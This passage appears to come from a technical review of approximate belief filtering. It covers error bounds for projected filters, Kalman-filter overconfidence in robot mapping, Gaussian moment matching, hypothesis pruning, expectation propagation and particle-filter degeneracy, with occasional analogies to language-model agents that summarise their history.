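Even-Dar and colleagues were interested in filters whose model of the world is slightly wrong. If the various inaccuracies add at most ε per step, they prove that the expected error satisfies

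$$E_{t+1} \le E_t + \varepsilon - \alpha E_t^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\omega^2}{2\ln^2(N/u)}$$

$N$ is the number of states. At each step the filter mixes in a small share $u$ of the uniform distribution, so that no state's probability falls too low for later evidence to raise it again. This mixing adds some error, which ε includes. For a static fact, it amounts to treating the fact as if it might change.

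The correction grows with the square of the error, so if a filter starts with the exact belief, its error never exceeds $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$. For a fact with two possible values, the alarm above, $u$ = 0.1% and ε = 0.01, that limit is about 1.5 nats. The bound tε passes this limit after about 150 updates. But an error of 1.5 nats is still large, since the filter could give the truth a probability of only 22%. Halving the limit requires cutting ε to about a quarter. Even-Dar and colleagues state that an equivalent theorem holds for filters that also project their beliefs, but they leave out the proof.

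Golowich and colleagues obtained a much faster rate from the same condition, which they call observability. They also assume nothing about how the world changes. In their theorem, an agent discards its belief, starts again from the uniform distribution and then updates exactly. After $t$ steps, its expected L1 distance from the exact belief is at most

$$(1-\omega^4)^t\, S$$

where $S$ is the number of states. With ω = 0.5, the bound falls by about 6% per step. The earlier technique of Even-Dar and colleagues guarantees only that error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps. With an exponential rate, each further cut to a tenth takes the same number of extra steps.

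Golowich and colleagues conclude that, in such a world, an agent can act nearly optimally using only a short window of recent actions and observations. However, the theorem covers a single loss of information followed by exact updates, so it doesn't directly bound the error of a filter that projects after every step.

The condition is also hard to meet, because every observation has to carry some information about every possible difference between beliefs. This requires at least as many possible observations as states, which is about a billion for 30 yes-or-no variables. A coding agent that opens one file at a time learns nothing about unrelated files, so ω is zero for its task as a whole. The same problem arises when a user gives an instruction only once, since later observations may not repeat it.

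Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) weaken the requirement in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. They call a system ρ-decodable if one can guess the state correctly from a single observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Observability implies this for some ρ, but a system can be decodable with fewer observations than states. For example, if each observation could have come from at most two states, guessing between them gives ρ = 0.5. The chance that the last seven guesses were all wrong is then below 1%. The agent doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep its recent actions and observations, along with a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct guess was. Dobson and colleagues prove that this is enough for nearly optimal planning.

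Their argument holds even if old errors fade slowly. In one decodable system they construct, the number of steps needed to overcome a wrong starting belief grows in proportion to the number of states. A compact record can therefore support good decisions even when a filter recovers slowly from errors.

### Overconfidence about a fixed map

Robot map-building is a practical test of how filters handle static facts. The robot starts with an uncertain position and heading, and has to work out both the map and its own location by measuring the distance and direction of landmarks. The landmarks do not move, so γ is zero.

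The classic method is the extended Kalman filter, which keeps a joint Gaussian belief about the robot and all the landmarks. Distance and direction are not linear functions of position, so the filter replaces them at each step with linear approximations around its latest estimate. This also forces the belief back into a simple family after every update, though not by minimising KL divergence.

Measurements relative to the robot can't reveal where the whole map lies or which way it is turned, because they stay the same if the robot and the landmarks all shift or rotate together. In the terms above, ω is zero, because beliefs that differ only by such a shift or rotation give identical forecasts.

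Julier and Uhlmann (2001), in *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, showed that the filter's uncertainty about the robot's heading nevertheless shrinks. They first considered a robot that stands still and measures one landmark repeatedly. They proved that the heading uncertainty stays correct only if the filter's estimate of the landmark's direction never changes from its first value, which measurement noise makes practically impossible. In their simulation, the standard deviation of the heading started at 5 degrees and the variance fell below 6% of its initial value, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 degrees, even though the measurements gave no information about the heading. Increasing the sensor noise that the filter assumes does not remove the problem.

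They then simulated a robot driving in a circle among five landmarks. For the first 3,000 steps, the errors stayed within the filter's reported range. Before step 5,000, after about 1,000 updates per landmark, the map had become inconsistent, meaning that the reported uncertainty no longer covered the real errors. Julier and Uhlmann suggest that other researchers had missed this because most published experiments covered only a few hundred steps. The few long experiments had used a compass, which greatly slows the divergence because it measures heading directly, as the landmark measurements do not.

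Later studies of simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) compared errors with reported uncertainty using the normalised estimation error squared (NEES). For a single quantity, this is the squared error divided by the variance that the filter reports. If the filter's uncertainty is right, the average equals the number of quantities estimated, which is 2 for a landmark's position and 3 for the robot's position and heading. A higher average means that the filter is overconfident. *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* (Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis, 2008) reports that simulations by Tim Bailey and others in 2006 pointed to uncertainty about heading as the main cause of this overconfidence. *Consistency of the FastSLAM algorithm* (Bailey, Nieto and Nebot, 2006) found that particle-based mapping also becomes overconfident in the long run.

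Huang and colleagues traced the false certainty to the linear approximations. At each step the filter recalculates them around a new estimate, so the changes that leave the measurements the same differ slightly from one approximation to the next. The filter treats this difference as information about heading. To fix this, Huang and colleagues calculated the approximations from the first estimate of each landmark's position and the robot's estimated position before the latest correction. Each approximation is less accurate than before, but in all of them rotating everything together has no effect on the measurements.

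They tested the repair in 100 simulations of a robot driving ten times around a circle with 20 landmarks. The ideal filter in the table calculates its approximations from the true positions, which is possible only in a simulation.

| Filter | Landmark NEES (should be 2) | Robot NEES (should be 3) | Typical landmark error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.93 | 12.79 | 2.08 m |
| Repaired | 2.35 | 3.68 | 0.98 m |
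| Ideal | 2.1 | 3.05 | 0.95 m |

The standard filter's landmark errors were about 2.5 times as large as it reported, and about twice as large as those of the repaired filter. Huang and colleagues deliberately used noisier sensors than usual to make the effect easier to see, so a real robot may do better. Still, the experiments show that repeated compression can create certainty as well as lose information. The equivalent in a written summary would be a guess that, without new evidence, becomes a flat statement after several rewrites, although the mechanism would be different.

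### From belief error to bad decisions

An error in the belief harms an agent only if it leads to a worse decision. McAllester and Singh (2013, originally 1999), in *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, derive a limit on this harm from the belief error. Their agent earns at most $R$ per step, and a reward one step later counts for λ times as much. If the world mixes at rate γ, the expected loss compared with optimal behaviour is at most

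$$\frac{3R}{(1-\lambda)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

plus a small term for imperfect planning. With $R$ = 1, λ = 0.9, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 95. The agent's total discounted reward can never exceed 10, so this guarantees nothing. Getting the limit down to 1 would require an ε of about one millionth of a nat.

McAllester and Singh prove a bound on the loss that grows linearly with time and does not require the world to mix. The bound depends on ε, the largest L1 distance between the filter's belief just before a projection and just after it. Calculating ε does not require knowing the exact belief. With an ε of 0.00001, the bound starts at 0.12 and rises by 0.012 per step, so it exceeds 10 after about 800 steps.

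Poupart and Boutilier (2000), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, argue that bounds of this kind are unlikely to be useful in practice, because they assume that every belief error does the most harm an error of its size could do. Their example is a factory in which one machine stamps four parts. The machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. A faulty machine has an 80% chance of spoiling each of the first two parts, and a sound one has a 10% chance. The third and fourth parts are less sensitive, and the same chances for each of them are 10% and 5%.

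The factory decides separately whether to process parts 1 and 2. Processing a part earns 8 if it is sound and nothing if it is faulty, while rejecting it earns 4, so the best choice for each part depends only on that part's chance of being faulty. The two parts are strongly linked, and treating them as independent adds 0.13 nats of error but doesn't change either decision.

Parts 3 and 4 go through another machine together. Processing them earns 16 if both are sound and 8 if one is faulty, but costs 2,000 if both are faulty. Rejecting them earns 3.3. The exact chance that both are faulty is 0.625%, which makes processing worth 2.3 on average, so the factory should reject them. If the filter treats the parts as independent, its estimate of that chance falls to about 0.56% and processing seems to be worth 3.55. The factory then processes them and earns 1.0 less on average than it would by rejecting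 them. The error that causes this loss is 0.00004 nats, less than 1/3,000 of the harmless error.

Poupart and Boutilier compared two filters that each keep only one of these links. The errors below are larger than the figures above because both filters also lose the links between the parts and the stamping machine.

| Link that the filter keeps | KL divergence | L1 distance | Lost value |
|---|---|---|---|
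| Parts 1 and 2 | 0.43 nats | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| Parts 3 and 4 | 0.56 nats | 0.95 | 0 |

The filter that loses money scores better on both measures. Poupart and Boutilier then drew 1,000 random starting probabilities. Keeping only the link between parts 1 and 2 led to a wrong action in 520 cases, with an average loss of 0.69.

They designed the example to make this point, so it doesn't establish how often KL divergence misleads in practice. It does give a reason to choose what to keep by its effect on decisions. Their method, value-directed approximation, starts from a complete solution of the decision problem. For each plan that might be optimal, it finds the other plans that a given projection could make the agent switch to, and calculates the largest possible loss from switching. The sum of these losses over the remaining stages is an upper bound on the total loss. In the factory, a search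 based on this method keeps the link between the stamping machine and part 3 until part 4 has been stamped, then keeps only the link between parts 3 and 4. These calculations can take far longer than solving the decision problem. A follow-up, *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (2013), speeds them up but gives looser bounds.

Dropping correlations can improve an agent's decisions. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States*, trained neural networks to choose actions from either a full belief or a factored one. In a navigation task, separating the robot's position from its heading hurt performance, because the best direction to face depends on where the robot is. But in a task of maintaining a four-component machine, the factored belief needed 16 numbers instead of 256, and the network that used it learned a better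 policy in 4.7 minutes instead of 2.6 hours. A smaller network is also easier to train, so this result doesn't show that the discarded correlations were worthless.

Value-directed compression depends on knowing which decisions are still to come. A language-model agent often lacks this information when it compacts its history, because the user may ask for something new. The factory would have the same problem if it later decided to sell parts 1 and 2 as a pair, with a large penalty if both were faulty. The link between the two parts would then matter, but the filter would already have discarded it.

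## Theory and worked examples: what moment matching discards

An agent that can't foresee its decisions needs a general rule for what to keep. For continuous quantities such as a position or a flow rate, the usual rule is to keep the mean and variance. An assumed-density filter with a Gaussian family predicts and corrects like any other filter. It then stores the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the corrected belief and discards everything else.

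Minka (2001), in *A family of algorithms for approximate Bayesian inference*, notes that statisticians, AI researchers and control engineers each proposed assumed-density filtering independently. The name comes from the control engineers, and others call the method online Bayesian learning or moment matching. Boyen and Koller's factored filter is another instance. It keeps each factor's own distribution instead of a mean and variance.

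### Why the nearest Gaussian has the same mean and variance

Matching the mean and variance doesn't involve calculating KL divergence, but it does minimise it. Zhou, Fu and Marcus, in *Solving Continuous-State POMDPs via Density Projection*, give a short proof that covers any exponential family, meaning a family of distributions of the form

$$f_\theta(x) = \exp\big[\theta \cdot c(x) - \varphi(\theta)\big]$$

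Here $c(x)$ is a fixed list of functions, θ is a list of adjustable weights, and φ(θ) makes the total probability equal one. For Gaussians the list is $x$ and $x^2$. The divergence of the belief $b$ from a member of the family is then

$$D(b \,\|\, f_\theta) = \int b(x)\ln b(x)\,dx \;-\; \theta \cdot \mathbb{E}_b[c(x)] \;+\; \varphi(\theta)$$

The first term does not depend on θ. In the second, the belief enters only through its averages of the functions in $c$, so nothing else about its shape can affect the choice of θ. The slope of φ with respect to each weight is the average of the matching function under $f_\theta$. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero therefore gives

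$$\mathbb{E}_{f_\theta}[c_j(x)] = \mathbb{E}_b[c_j(x)] \quad \text{for every } j$$

This minimum is unique because the expression is strictly convex in θ. The Gaussian that matches a belief's averages of $x$ and $x^2$ also matches its mean and variance, so it is the Gaussian that the filter stores. Two beliefs with the same mean and variance become identical after projection, even if one has a single peak and the other has two.

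### Two peaks become one

Suppose a robot in a corridor knows it is beside one of two identical doors, one three metres to the left of a marker and the other three metres to the right. Its belief about its position is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, ½N(−3, 1) + ½N(3, 1), where the second number is the variance. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 10, of which 1 comes from the width of each peak and 9 from the squared distance between each peak and the mean. Projection onto a single Gaussian therefore gives N(0, 10).

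At the marker, the Gaussian has a density of 0.126 and the exact belief has 0.004. The marker is now the robot's most likely position under the Gaussian, although the robot is almost certainly not there. The projection loses 0.46 nats of information.

Next the robot gets a position reading of 2, with a variance of 4. In the exact belief, the reading moves the left peak from −3 to −2 and the right peak from 3 to 2.8, and narrows both to a variance of 0.8. The reading was much more likely under the right peak, so that peak now has 92% of the probability and the left peak has 8%. The exact mean is 0.917 × 2.8 − 0.083 × 2 = 2.40. The Gaussian filter takes a weighted average of the reading and its stored mean of 0, which gives 2 × 10/14 = 1.43. It puts a 20% chance on the robot being left of the marker, compared with 8% in the exact belief.

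More readings of the same kind would repair most of this. The filter's variance of 10 correctly reflects how unreliable its mean is, so new data quickly outweigh it. Another filter might simplify the belief by keeping just one peak, N(3, 1). The table shows each belief's mean after more readings, with no further projections, if the robot is really at the left door and its readings average −3.

| Number of readings | Exact belief | Both peaks merged | Only the right peak kept |
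|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −2.87 | −2.14 | 1.8 |
| 4 | −3.00 | −2.73 | 0 |
| 12 | −3.00 | −2.90 | −1.5 |
| 36 | −3.00 | −2.97 | −2.4 |

Keeping the wrong peak is much worse because the stored variance of 1 is false. KL divergence reflects this, at 8.3 nats for the single peak and 0.46 for the merged Gaussian. But Minka points out that variational approximations, a rival group of methods, minimise $D(q \,\|\, p)$ instead of $D(p \,\|\, q)$, where $q$ is the approximation. In that direction the single peak has the lower divergence, at 0.69 nats against 0.94 for the merged Gaussian. A written summary that commits to one hypothesis resembles compression that minimises $D(q \,\|\, p)$.

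Later readings can't restore the fact that the robot is beside a door. Suppose its next observation reveals only that it is right of the marker. The exact belief then places it at 3.0 metres with a standard deviation of 1.0, because only one door is on that side. The Gaussian filter places it at 2.5 metres with a standard deviation of 1.9. To match the accuracy of the exact belief, the robot has to measure its position or observe the door again.

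### Systems that switch between modes

Two-peaked beliefs are common in systems that switch between modes, like the valve in the first section. With $K$ modes, the exact belief has $K^t$ Gaussians after $t$ steps. In *A New Smoothing Algorithm for Jump Markov Linear Systems*, Balenzuela, Wills and colleagues (2020) estimate past states from a complete record. The number of Gaussians grows the same way there, and they also cap it.

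There are two basic ways to do this, merging and pruning. Merging replaces several components with one Gaussian by moment matching:

$$m = \sum_i w_i m_i, \qquad v = \sum_i w_i\big[v_i + (m_i - m)^2\big]$$

where $w_i$, $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the weights (rescaled to add up to one), means and variances of the components. The robot's N(0, 10) came from this formula. Murphy (2002), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, describes a common version that keeps one Gaussian for each current mode. At each step the $K$ Gaussians become $K^2$, and the filter merges those that end in the same mode. A cheaper version, the interacting multiple models filter, mixes the Gaussians before the update and so needs only $K$ updates per step. With ten modes, that is 10 instead of 100.

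Pruning deletes components. A filter can keep the $H$ most likely components, extend each to every mode, and again keep the $H$ most likely results. *A Bayesian Filtering Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Models* (2017) also mentions resampling, which chooses the survivors at random according to their weights. Murphy describes a simpler rule for tracking a missile among decoys, where any radar return may come from the missile or from something else. The filter accepts a return if it falls within the region that should contain the missile with 95% probability, and ignores it otherwise. This rule keeps a single hypothesis, and Murphy expects it to fail about once in 20 steps, though later returns can sometimes correct the mistake.

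Pruning is dangerous in fault diagnosis because a fault is nearly always an improbable explanation at first. A standard test problem, which Murphy also covers, involves connected water tanks whose pipes can block or burst and whose flow sensors sometimes give false readings. Suppose a pipe has a 0.1% chance of bursting at each step and, once burst, stays burst. While the pipe is intact, its sensor reads low only by error, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step, independently of other steps. The pipe then bursts, and every reading from then on is low.

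| Low readings in a row | Exact probability of a burst | Probability of a burst if the filter keeps only the likeliest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9%, then deleted |
| 2 | 91% | 9%, then deleted |
| 3 | 99.9% | 9%, then deleted |

After the first low reading, a sensor error is ten times as likely as a burst, so the filter deletes the burst hypothesis. The second reading must then be either another sensor error or a new burst, and the odds are again ten to one. Each deletion discards only 9% of the probability, yet the filter will keep reporting sensor errors however many more readings arrive. Merging by current mode avoids the problem in this case because it carries the 9% forward.

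Keeping a longer list of hypotheses helps less than one might expect, because many of them can be slight variations of the most likely one. *Additional Hypothesis Merging and Truncation*, part of a description of a target-tracking algorithm, therefore recommends merging similar hypotheses before pruning. This leaves room for less likely but clearly different hypotheses, which later evidence may favour. Lerner and Parr (2001), in *Inference in Hybrid Networks*, instead generate components in order of their prior probability, and report promising results on large diagnosis problems.

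### Why the order of the data matters

With exact updating, the order in which observations of a static fact arrive does not affect the final belief, because multiplying likelihoods gives the same product in any order. With projection, order can matter because what the filter discards after each observation depends on the current belief, which depends on which observations came first.

Minka demonstrates this with the clutter problem, where the goal is to estimate a fixed number θ from measurements. Half of the measurements are noisy readings of θ with variance 1, and the other half are clutter drawn from N(0, 10) regardless of θ. The belief about θ starts as N(0, 100). Each unlabeled measurement could be real or clutter, so it doubles the number of Gaussians in the exact belief.

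The assumed-density filter keeps one Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. For a new measurement $x$, it calculates the probability $r$ that $x$ is real and then moves its mean part of the way towards $x$:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + r\,\frac{v}{v+1}\,(x - m)$$

Since $r$ depends on the current belief, a measurement's influence can depend on when it arrives. Suppose the two measurements are 2 and −3. The exact mean of θ is −0.35, but the filter's mean is −0.67 if it processes 2 first and −0.08 if it processes −3 first. In both cases the later measurement has too much influence because the earlier one has already narrowed the belief, which in this example makes the later one look more likely to be real.

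Minka ran the filter on three random orderings of one dataset with θ = 2 and got visibly different beliefs. He had no theory to explain this, but observed that errors grow when similar measurements arrive in a row, and that sorted data are especially bad. The filter becomes too confident about one region before it processes data from elsewhere. Agents often receive similar observations in a row, since they tend to finish with one file or customer before moving on to the next.

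### Going back over the data

Minka's remedy, expectation propagation, is based on a different view of the filter's updates. Processing a measurement and projecting the result has the same effect on the belief as replacing the measurement's true likelihood with a simpler, Gaussian-shaped factor and then updating exactly. The final belief is the starting belief multiplied by all these factors. The problem is that the filter computed the early factors from beliefs based on very little data.

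Expectation propagation stores the factors separately and improves them one at a time. It first divides the current belief by the factor, which leaves a belief based on all the other measurements. It then multiplies this remaining belief by the true likelihood of that factor's measurement, projects the result onto a Gaussian, and computes the new factor that would turn the remaining belief into this Gaussian. It repeats this over the data until the factors stop changing, typically after four or five passes. The first pass is identical to assumed-density filtering.

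For the two measurements above, the method converges to about −0.43 regardless of their order. This is closer to the exact −0.35 than the filter's estimate in either order. The remaining error comes from describing a belief with several peaks by a single Gaussian, and extra passes can't change that.

As with loopy belief propagation, the extra passes require the original measurements. Running backwards over stored beliefs doesn't recover what the filter discarded. For systems that switch modes, Murphy suggests a compromise of repeating the passes within a window of recent observations. An agent that keeps its latest turns word for word could do something similar, but anything older would remain as the first pass left it.

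Minka tested expectation propagation on the clutter problem against Laplace's method and variational Bayes, which also fit a Gaussian, and against importance sampling and Gibbs sampling, which draw random samples. In tests with 20 and 200 measurements, he plotted the error in the mean of θ and in the overall probability of the data against the amount of computation. The single pass of assumed-density filtering was clearly worse than Laplace's method and variational Bayes. With further passes, the same approximation went, in Minka's words, "from last place to first". The Gaussian family was the same throughout, so most of the single-pass filter's error came from choosing its factors too early.

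The comparison uses typical runs rather than averages over many datasets, and Minka warns against reading too much into the exact curves, because convergence depends on the data and their order. The method can also fail outright because a factor can have a negative variance. This makes sense when a surprising measurement should leave the belief less certain, but such factors sometimes combine into something that isn't a probability distribution.

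This happened on 20 measurements for which the exact belief had three separate peaks. Forcing all the variances to be positive made the method converge, but only to one of the peaks. Laplace's method and variational Bayes did worse. For all three methods, the error in the mean grew with further passes as they concentrated on a single peak. The sampling methods had little trouble. Revisiting the data is therefore a good remedy for order dependence, but it helps little when the approximating family can't represent the belief.

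### Error bounds for Gaussian and similar filters

The ε/γ bound applies to worlds with finitely many states. For continuous ones, Zhou and colleagues analyse a filter that projects onto an exponential family after each observation. It calculates the averages from $N$ random samples, because exact ones are rarely available. They measure error by how far the filter can be wrong, on average over its random samples, about the mean of any quantity that stays between −1 and 1. Their bound amounts to

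$$e_t = a_t\, e_{t-1} + \varepsilon + \frac{d_t}{\sqrt N}$$

The first term is the error inherited from earlier steps, ε is the new error from projection, and the last term is the error from using a limited number of samples. The structure is the same as in Boyen and Koller's argument, with $a_t$ in place of 1 − γ, but Zhou and colleagues prove only that some number $a_t$ exists. If $a_t$ were always 0.8, projection errors could add up to at most 5ε. After 100 steps, the limit would be 100ε if $a_t$ were always 1, and about 2,600ε if it were always 1.05. Their bound holds for any given sequence of observations, including improbable ones that magnify old errors, so there is no reason to expect $a_t$ to stay below 1. They note that the sampling term grows with time and that keeping it small requires more and more samples.

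Their result does improve on earlier work by assuming less about projection. The earlier analysis required the exact belief to stay close to the simpler family at all times. Zhou and colleagues require only that a belief that starts inside the family is still close to it after one exact update. The robot's belief would violate the first condition as soon as it had two peaks. Whether it met the second would depend on how often a single observation could split one peak into two. The theorem also needs the functions in $c(x)$ to be bounded. For a Gaussian these are $x$ and $x^2$, which are unbounded unless the state has a limited range, so strictly speaking the bound does not cover the Gaussian, the most popular family.

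They also bound the harm to decisions. If a cost one step later counts for λ times as much, the extra cost of acting on projected beliefs is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon_1 + \lambda(\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3)}{1-\lambda}$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the most that projection can change the expected cost of the next action. The terms $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ limit how much long-run costs can differ between beliefs that give nearly the same immediate costs. With λ = 0.9 and all three terms equal to 0.01, the bound is 0.38. The bound measures errors by their cost, as Poupart and Boutilier recommended, but $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ may be large if the discarded information matters only later. For example, which door the robot is beside may make no difference to its next move but still determine whether it finds the right room.

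### When a Gaussian is good enough

A Gaussian is exact for linear systems with Gaussian noise. In other systems, it works well when the true belief has one peak and the system is close to linear over the width of that peak. It also works well for a mixture of two Gaussians whose means are close together. An equal mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) has a single peak, and projecting it onto a Gaussian loses only about 0.01 nats, compared with 0.46 for the robot's two doors. More data also help. In Minka's comparison, all the Gaussian methods were more accurate with 200 measurements than with 20, because the exact belief became closer to Gaussian.

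In *Monitoring a Complex Physical System using a Hybrid Dynamic Bayes Net*, Lerner, Moses and colleagues (2013, originally 2002) used a Gaussian belief to track a much larger system, a NASA prototype that makes oxygen from carbon dioxide and might have to run on Mars for 500 days without human help. Their model had 184 continuous and 33 discrete variables at each step. The discrete variables were mostly switch settings and sensor faults, and the researchers treated all 33 as known, which removed the main source of multiple peaks in the belief.

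The system was far from linear, so the filter's accuracy depended heavily on how it calculated means and variances. If $x$ is N(0, 1), the extended Kalman filter's linear approximation predicts that $x^2$ is 0 with complete certainty, although its true average is 1. The unscented filter gets the average right by passing a few chosen points through the function and averaging the results. Lerner and colleagues used extensions of that method.

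Lerner and colleagues also had to stop errors from building up. The sensors had unknown biases that drifted, so the belief included an estimate of each bias. Unconstrained, these estimates could absorb every disagreement between model and data, and the filter could settle on a wrong state. They therefore multiplied each estimate by 0.97 at every step, so that without fresh evidence it would halve in about 23 steps. For the balance of hydrogen and carbon dioxide, which no sensor measured, they added an artificial pull towards the expected value. Both changes made old errors fade, which the real system didn't do, but neither made the model more faithful to the physics.

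A Gaussian belief can even outperform a richer one. *Filtering in hybrid dynamic Bayesian networks* reports that an unscented filter was more accurate and more robust than a generic particle filter on a water-tank fault problem, although a particle filter represents the belief with random samples and can in principle capture any shape. In an inventory problem with noisy stock counts, Zhou and colleagues found that acting on a Gaussian belief generally gave the lowest costs. But a policy that treated the estimated mean as the true stock level did nearly as well, so even using the variance helped little in that problem.

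Zhou and colleagues also cite a robot navigation problem in which a similar compression failed. The robot's stored belief consisted of its most likely position and a measure of its overall uncertainty. A robot with only a vague idea of its position and one that knows it is in one of two places can have the same stored belief, even though they may need to act differently.

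## Theory and simulation: how particle filters lose variety

Unlike a single Gaussian, a particle filter can represent the belief that a robot is beside one of two doors. It represents the belief with random samples called particles, each a specific guess at the state of the world. With 1,000 particles, about 500 would be near the left door, 500 near the right, and almost none at the marker in between. Given enough particles, the filter can represent a belief of any shape. Its errors come from having a limited number of particles and, over a long run, from those particles becoming too alike.

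### Propagate, weight, resample

The simplest particle filter is the bootstrap filter, which Gordon, Salmond and Smith proposed in 1993. Suppose it tracks the machine part from the first section, which breaks with probability 10% each hour. The part is sound in 900 of the filter's 1,000 particles and faulty in the other 100.

The filter first propagates the particles, applying the world's random changes to each one separately. About 90 of the sound ones break, leaving 810 sound and 190 faulty. When the alarm goes off, the filter weights each particle by the chance of an alarm in its state, which is 0.8 for faulty and 0.1 for sound. The faulty particles then have a total weight of 152 and the sound ones 81, so the estimated probability that the part is faulty is 65%, as in the exact calculation.

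Finally, the filter resamples. It draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and then gives the new particles equal weight. About 652 of them are faulty. Each faulty particle leaves 3.4 copies on average and each sound one leaves 0.4, so many of the sound ones disappear. Resampling adds a little noise to the current estimate, but it lets the filter concentrate on plausible states in later steps.

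A probability near 50% estimated from 1,000 independent particles is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. Halving this error takes four times as many particles.

### When a few particles carry all the weight

Degeneracy is the loss of variety among particles. One form of it occurs when a few particles carry nearly all the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

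where the weights $w_i$ add up to one. A thousand equal weights give an ESS of 1,000, and after the alarm it is about 420. If one particle has half the weight and the other 999 share the rest, the ESS is only 4.

A filter that never resamples multiplies each particle's weight by a new likelihood at every step, so small differences compound. Koskela, Johansen and colleagues note in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) that the variance of the filter's estimates usually grows exponentially with the length of the run.

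When many observations arrive at once, the weights can collapse in a single step. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated a state with $d$ independent components, each with a standard Gaussian belief and each observed with standard Gaussian noise. They used 316 particles for 10 components, 17,676 for 50 and 100,000 for 100. Despite this increase, the largest weight moved closer to one as $d$ grew.

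This happens because a particle's weight is a product of $d$ likelihoods, so its logarithm is a sum of $d$ terms. In this example the variance of the sum across particles averages 2.5 per component, which for 100 components gives a standard deviation τ of about 16. A particle whose log-likelihood is one standard deviation higher than another's therefore gets about 7 million times the weight. Slivinski and Snyder, in *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters*, restate an approximate formula for the largest weight among $N$ particles when the filter is close to collapse:

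$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_{\max}}\right] - 1 \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\ln N}}{\tau}$$

For 100 components, this gives a largest weight of about 81% with 1,000 particles and 77% with 100,000. Adding particles helps little because the largest weight depends on $N$ only through the square root of its logarithm.

Bengtsson and colleagues prove that the largest weight tends to one if ln $N$ grows more slowly than the cube root of $d$, where $N$ is the number of particles and $d$ is the number of components. For the all-Gaussian case they give a sharper threshold, with collapse whenever ln $N$ grows more slowly than $d$, so avoiding collapse requires $N$ to grow at least exponentially with $d$. In their simulations, noise with heavier tails slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

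*Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) uses simulations of the same kind of system to estimate that 200 components require at least 10¹¹ particles. Storing that many particles at eight bytes per component would take 160 terabytes. Weather models are much larger, with around ten million components.

The number of particles a filter needs depends less on the number of variables than on how strongly the observations distinguish between particles. That number grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood, so an agent's filter with 200 unknowns won't collapse immediately if it gets only one weak reading per step. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) expresses this idea in terms of an effective dimension.

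A filter can also use the new observation to decide where to move its particles, instead of using it only to weight them afterwards. Slivinski and Snyder found that this improved performance in a test system, but they cite earlier work showing that even the best version needs exponentially many particles. One difficulty is that the filter weights each particle as a whole. It may discard a particle with 95 accurate components and five very inaccurate ones, losing the accurate components too.

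### How resampling erases ancestry

Resampling prevents weights from concentrating over time, but it causes another form of degeneracy. It copies some particles several times and drops others, so after enough steps all the particles descend from a few ancestors.

This happens even when the observations carry no information. Suppose 1,000 particles have equal weights, and each new particle picks its parent at random from the previous 1,000. If $q$ particles at one step have descendants today, the expected number of their distinct parents is

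$$N - N\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{q}$$

With $N$ = 1,000, the current particles have about 632 parents. Applying the formula repeatedly gives about 158 ancestors ten steps back and about 20 ancestors 100 steps back. The other 980 particles from that time have no surviving descendants, even though no observation counted against them.

All the particles trace back to a single ancestor about 2,000 steps earlier, on average. Any two lines of descent merge with probability 1/1,000 per step, so the last two alone take about 1,000 steps on average to merge. Because that last wait varies widely, the total has a standard deviation of about 1,100 steps.

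Koskela and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ancestry of a large particle filter follows the Kingman coalescent, a model geneticists use to trace how a population's lines of descent merge. With unequal weights, the chance that two particles share a parent is Σw², or 1/ESS. If the ESS were 100 at every step, the common ancestor would therefore be about 200 steps back instead of 2,000. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (Brown, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to a broad class of resampling methods that add less noise.

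The lost ancestry makes the surviving history cheap to store. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, divide the family tree into a trunk, which is the single path that all particles share, and a crown of recent branches. They prove that after $T$ steps the expected number of stored states is at most

$$T + C N \ln N$$

where $C$ does not depend on $T$ or $N$. A full record of 1,000 particles over a million steps has a billion states. The trunk has at most a million, and the limit on the crown stays the same however long the run lasts. The proof assumes that no observation favours one state over another by more than a fixed factor. In 500 simulated runs of a plankton model that breaks this assumption, the size of the tree still followed the predicted pattern.

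The trunk is one randomly chosen history, so it gives no information about how uncertain the past is. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) stores only the branching points and the current particles, which takes at most twice as many entries as there are particles. It uses this smaller tree to help keep the particles varied.

### The present, the past and static facts

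Losing old ancestors doesn't necessarily harm the estimate of the current state. If the world mixes, a particle's distant past has little effect on its current state, and propagation keeps adding variety. Del Moral and Guionnet (2001) used this in *On the stability of interacting processes* to show that the error about the current state can stay bounded however long the filter runs.

Patrick Rebeschini and Ramon van Handel set out a simple form of the argument in *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* Suppose the probability density of moving from any state to any other always lies between $m$ and $1/m$, and let $e$ be the largest error that one round of sampling can add. The error that enters at step $s$ has shrunk by step $n$, and adding up the contributions gives

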